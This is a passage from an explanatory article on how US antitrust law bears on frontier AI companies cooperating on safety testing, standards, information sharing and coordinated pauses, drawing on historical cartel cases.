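The law covers experiments, tests of models and the exchange of research results, so Felstead expects it to cover many forms of safety work, such as jointly designing tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave. But it protects only people making or carrying out a contract, so an informal arrangement between two research teams may not qualify. The law also excludes most exchanges of information about prices and sales, and agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and it probably wouldn't cover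 a pause.

Felstead proposes adding an exception for time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review. Congress could instead copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do the same for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models, while still letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive behaviour.

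Official guidance would be quicker than a new law. The two agencies had general guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. In those guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most groups with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, or most research ventures that had at least three independent rivals. Frontier developers would rarely qualify, so Felstead wants new guidelines written with safety research in mind. But a new administration can withdraw guidance, and guidance can't stop a private lawsuit.

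### The Accord's regular meetings

The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Discussing how to monitor a model or choose an auditor should usually be legal under the rule of reason. But people who meet to discuss safety may also discuss release dates, prices or which customers to pursue, and a court can infer an illegal agreement from those discussions even if nobody signed anything.

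The president's approval alone does not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, and held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. The Defense Production Act does provide a legal defence for companies that carry out a voluntary agreement the president has approved for national defence. The Accord, as published, is not presented as such an agreement.

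Standards can also keep competitors out. In the 1980s makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to attend a safety association's annual meeting and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law, even though they had followed the association's voting rules. Six large AI companies could similarly write a standard that suits their own systems and is needlessly expensive for a start-up or a developer of open models to meet.

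The 1993 research law, as amended in 2004, also protects standards bodies, but only if they are open and balanced and have an appeals process. A closed group of six companies would probably not qualify, and the protection does not cover the companies that take part in a standards body. The signatories could reduce the risk by inviting smaller developers and customers, publishing minutes and having a lawyer stop any discussion of prices or release plans.

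### Could an exemption hide a cartel?

Opponents of an exemption can point to cases in which companies used technical cooperation to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the American government accused the main carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting the accusation was true. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, through regular technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

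The two AI companies in the earlier invented example would be tempted to restrict sales in the name of safety. Without an agreement, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400. If they agree to cut sales to 15 each, the price rises to 70 and each earns 450. Together they gain 100, while their customers lose 350. The companies would profit even if the cut did nothing for safety, so their enthusiasm for it would not be evidence that it was needed.

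An exemption for sharing information could cause the same problem. If one developer tells another that its next model will be three months late for safety reasons, the warning may help the other developer check its own models. But that developer also learns that it can compete less hard for three months. The Law Reform Institute's draft might exempt this message because it relates to a risk, though a court would still have to decide whether the message's real purpose was to prevent that risk.

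These cases are a strong argument against a broad exemption, but a weaker one against protecting the exchange of test results and accident reports. Developers can share those without learning each other's prices or release dates. They could also report to a government institute, which would remove commercial details before passing the information on.

For a pause, a government can avoid most of the antitrust risk by setting the condition itself. If it offered each developer a separate grant with the same testing rule, each would have an agreement with the government rather than with its rivals. The developers would still have to decide independently whether to accept. If they first met and agreed to accept only together, a court might again find an agreement among competitors. That risk complicates the cheapest scheme described earlier, in which each developer commits only once all the others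 have signed. The scheme would be reasonably safe for outside testing, but a version that delayed releases would probably need a law authorizing it.
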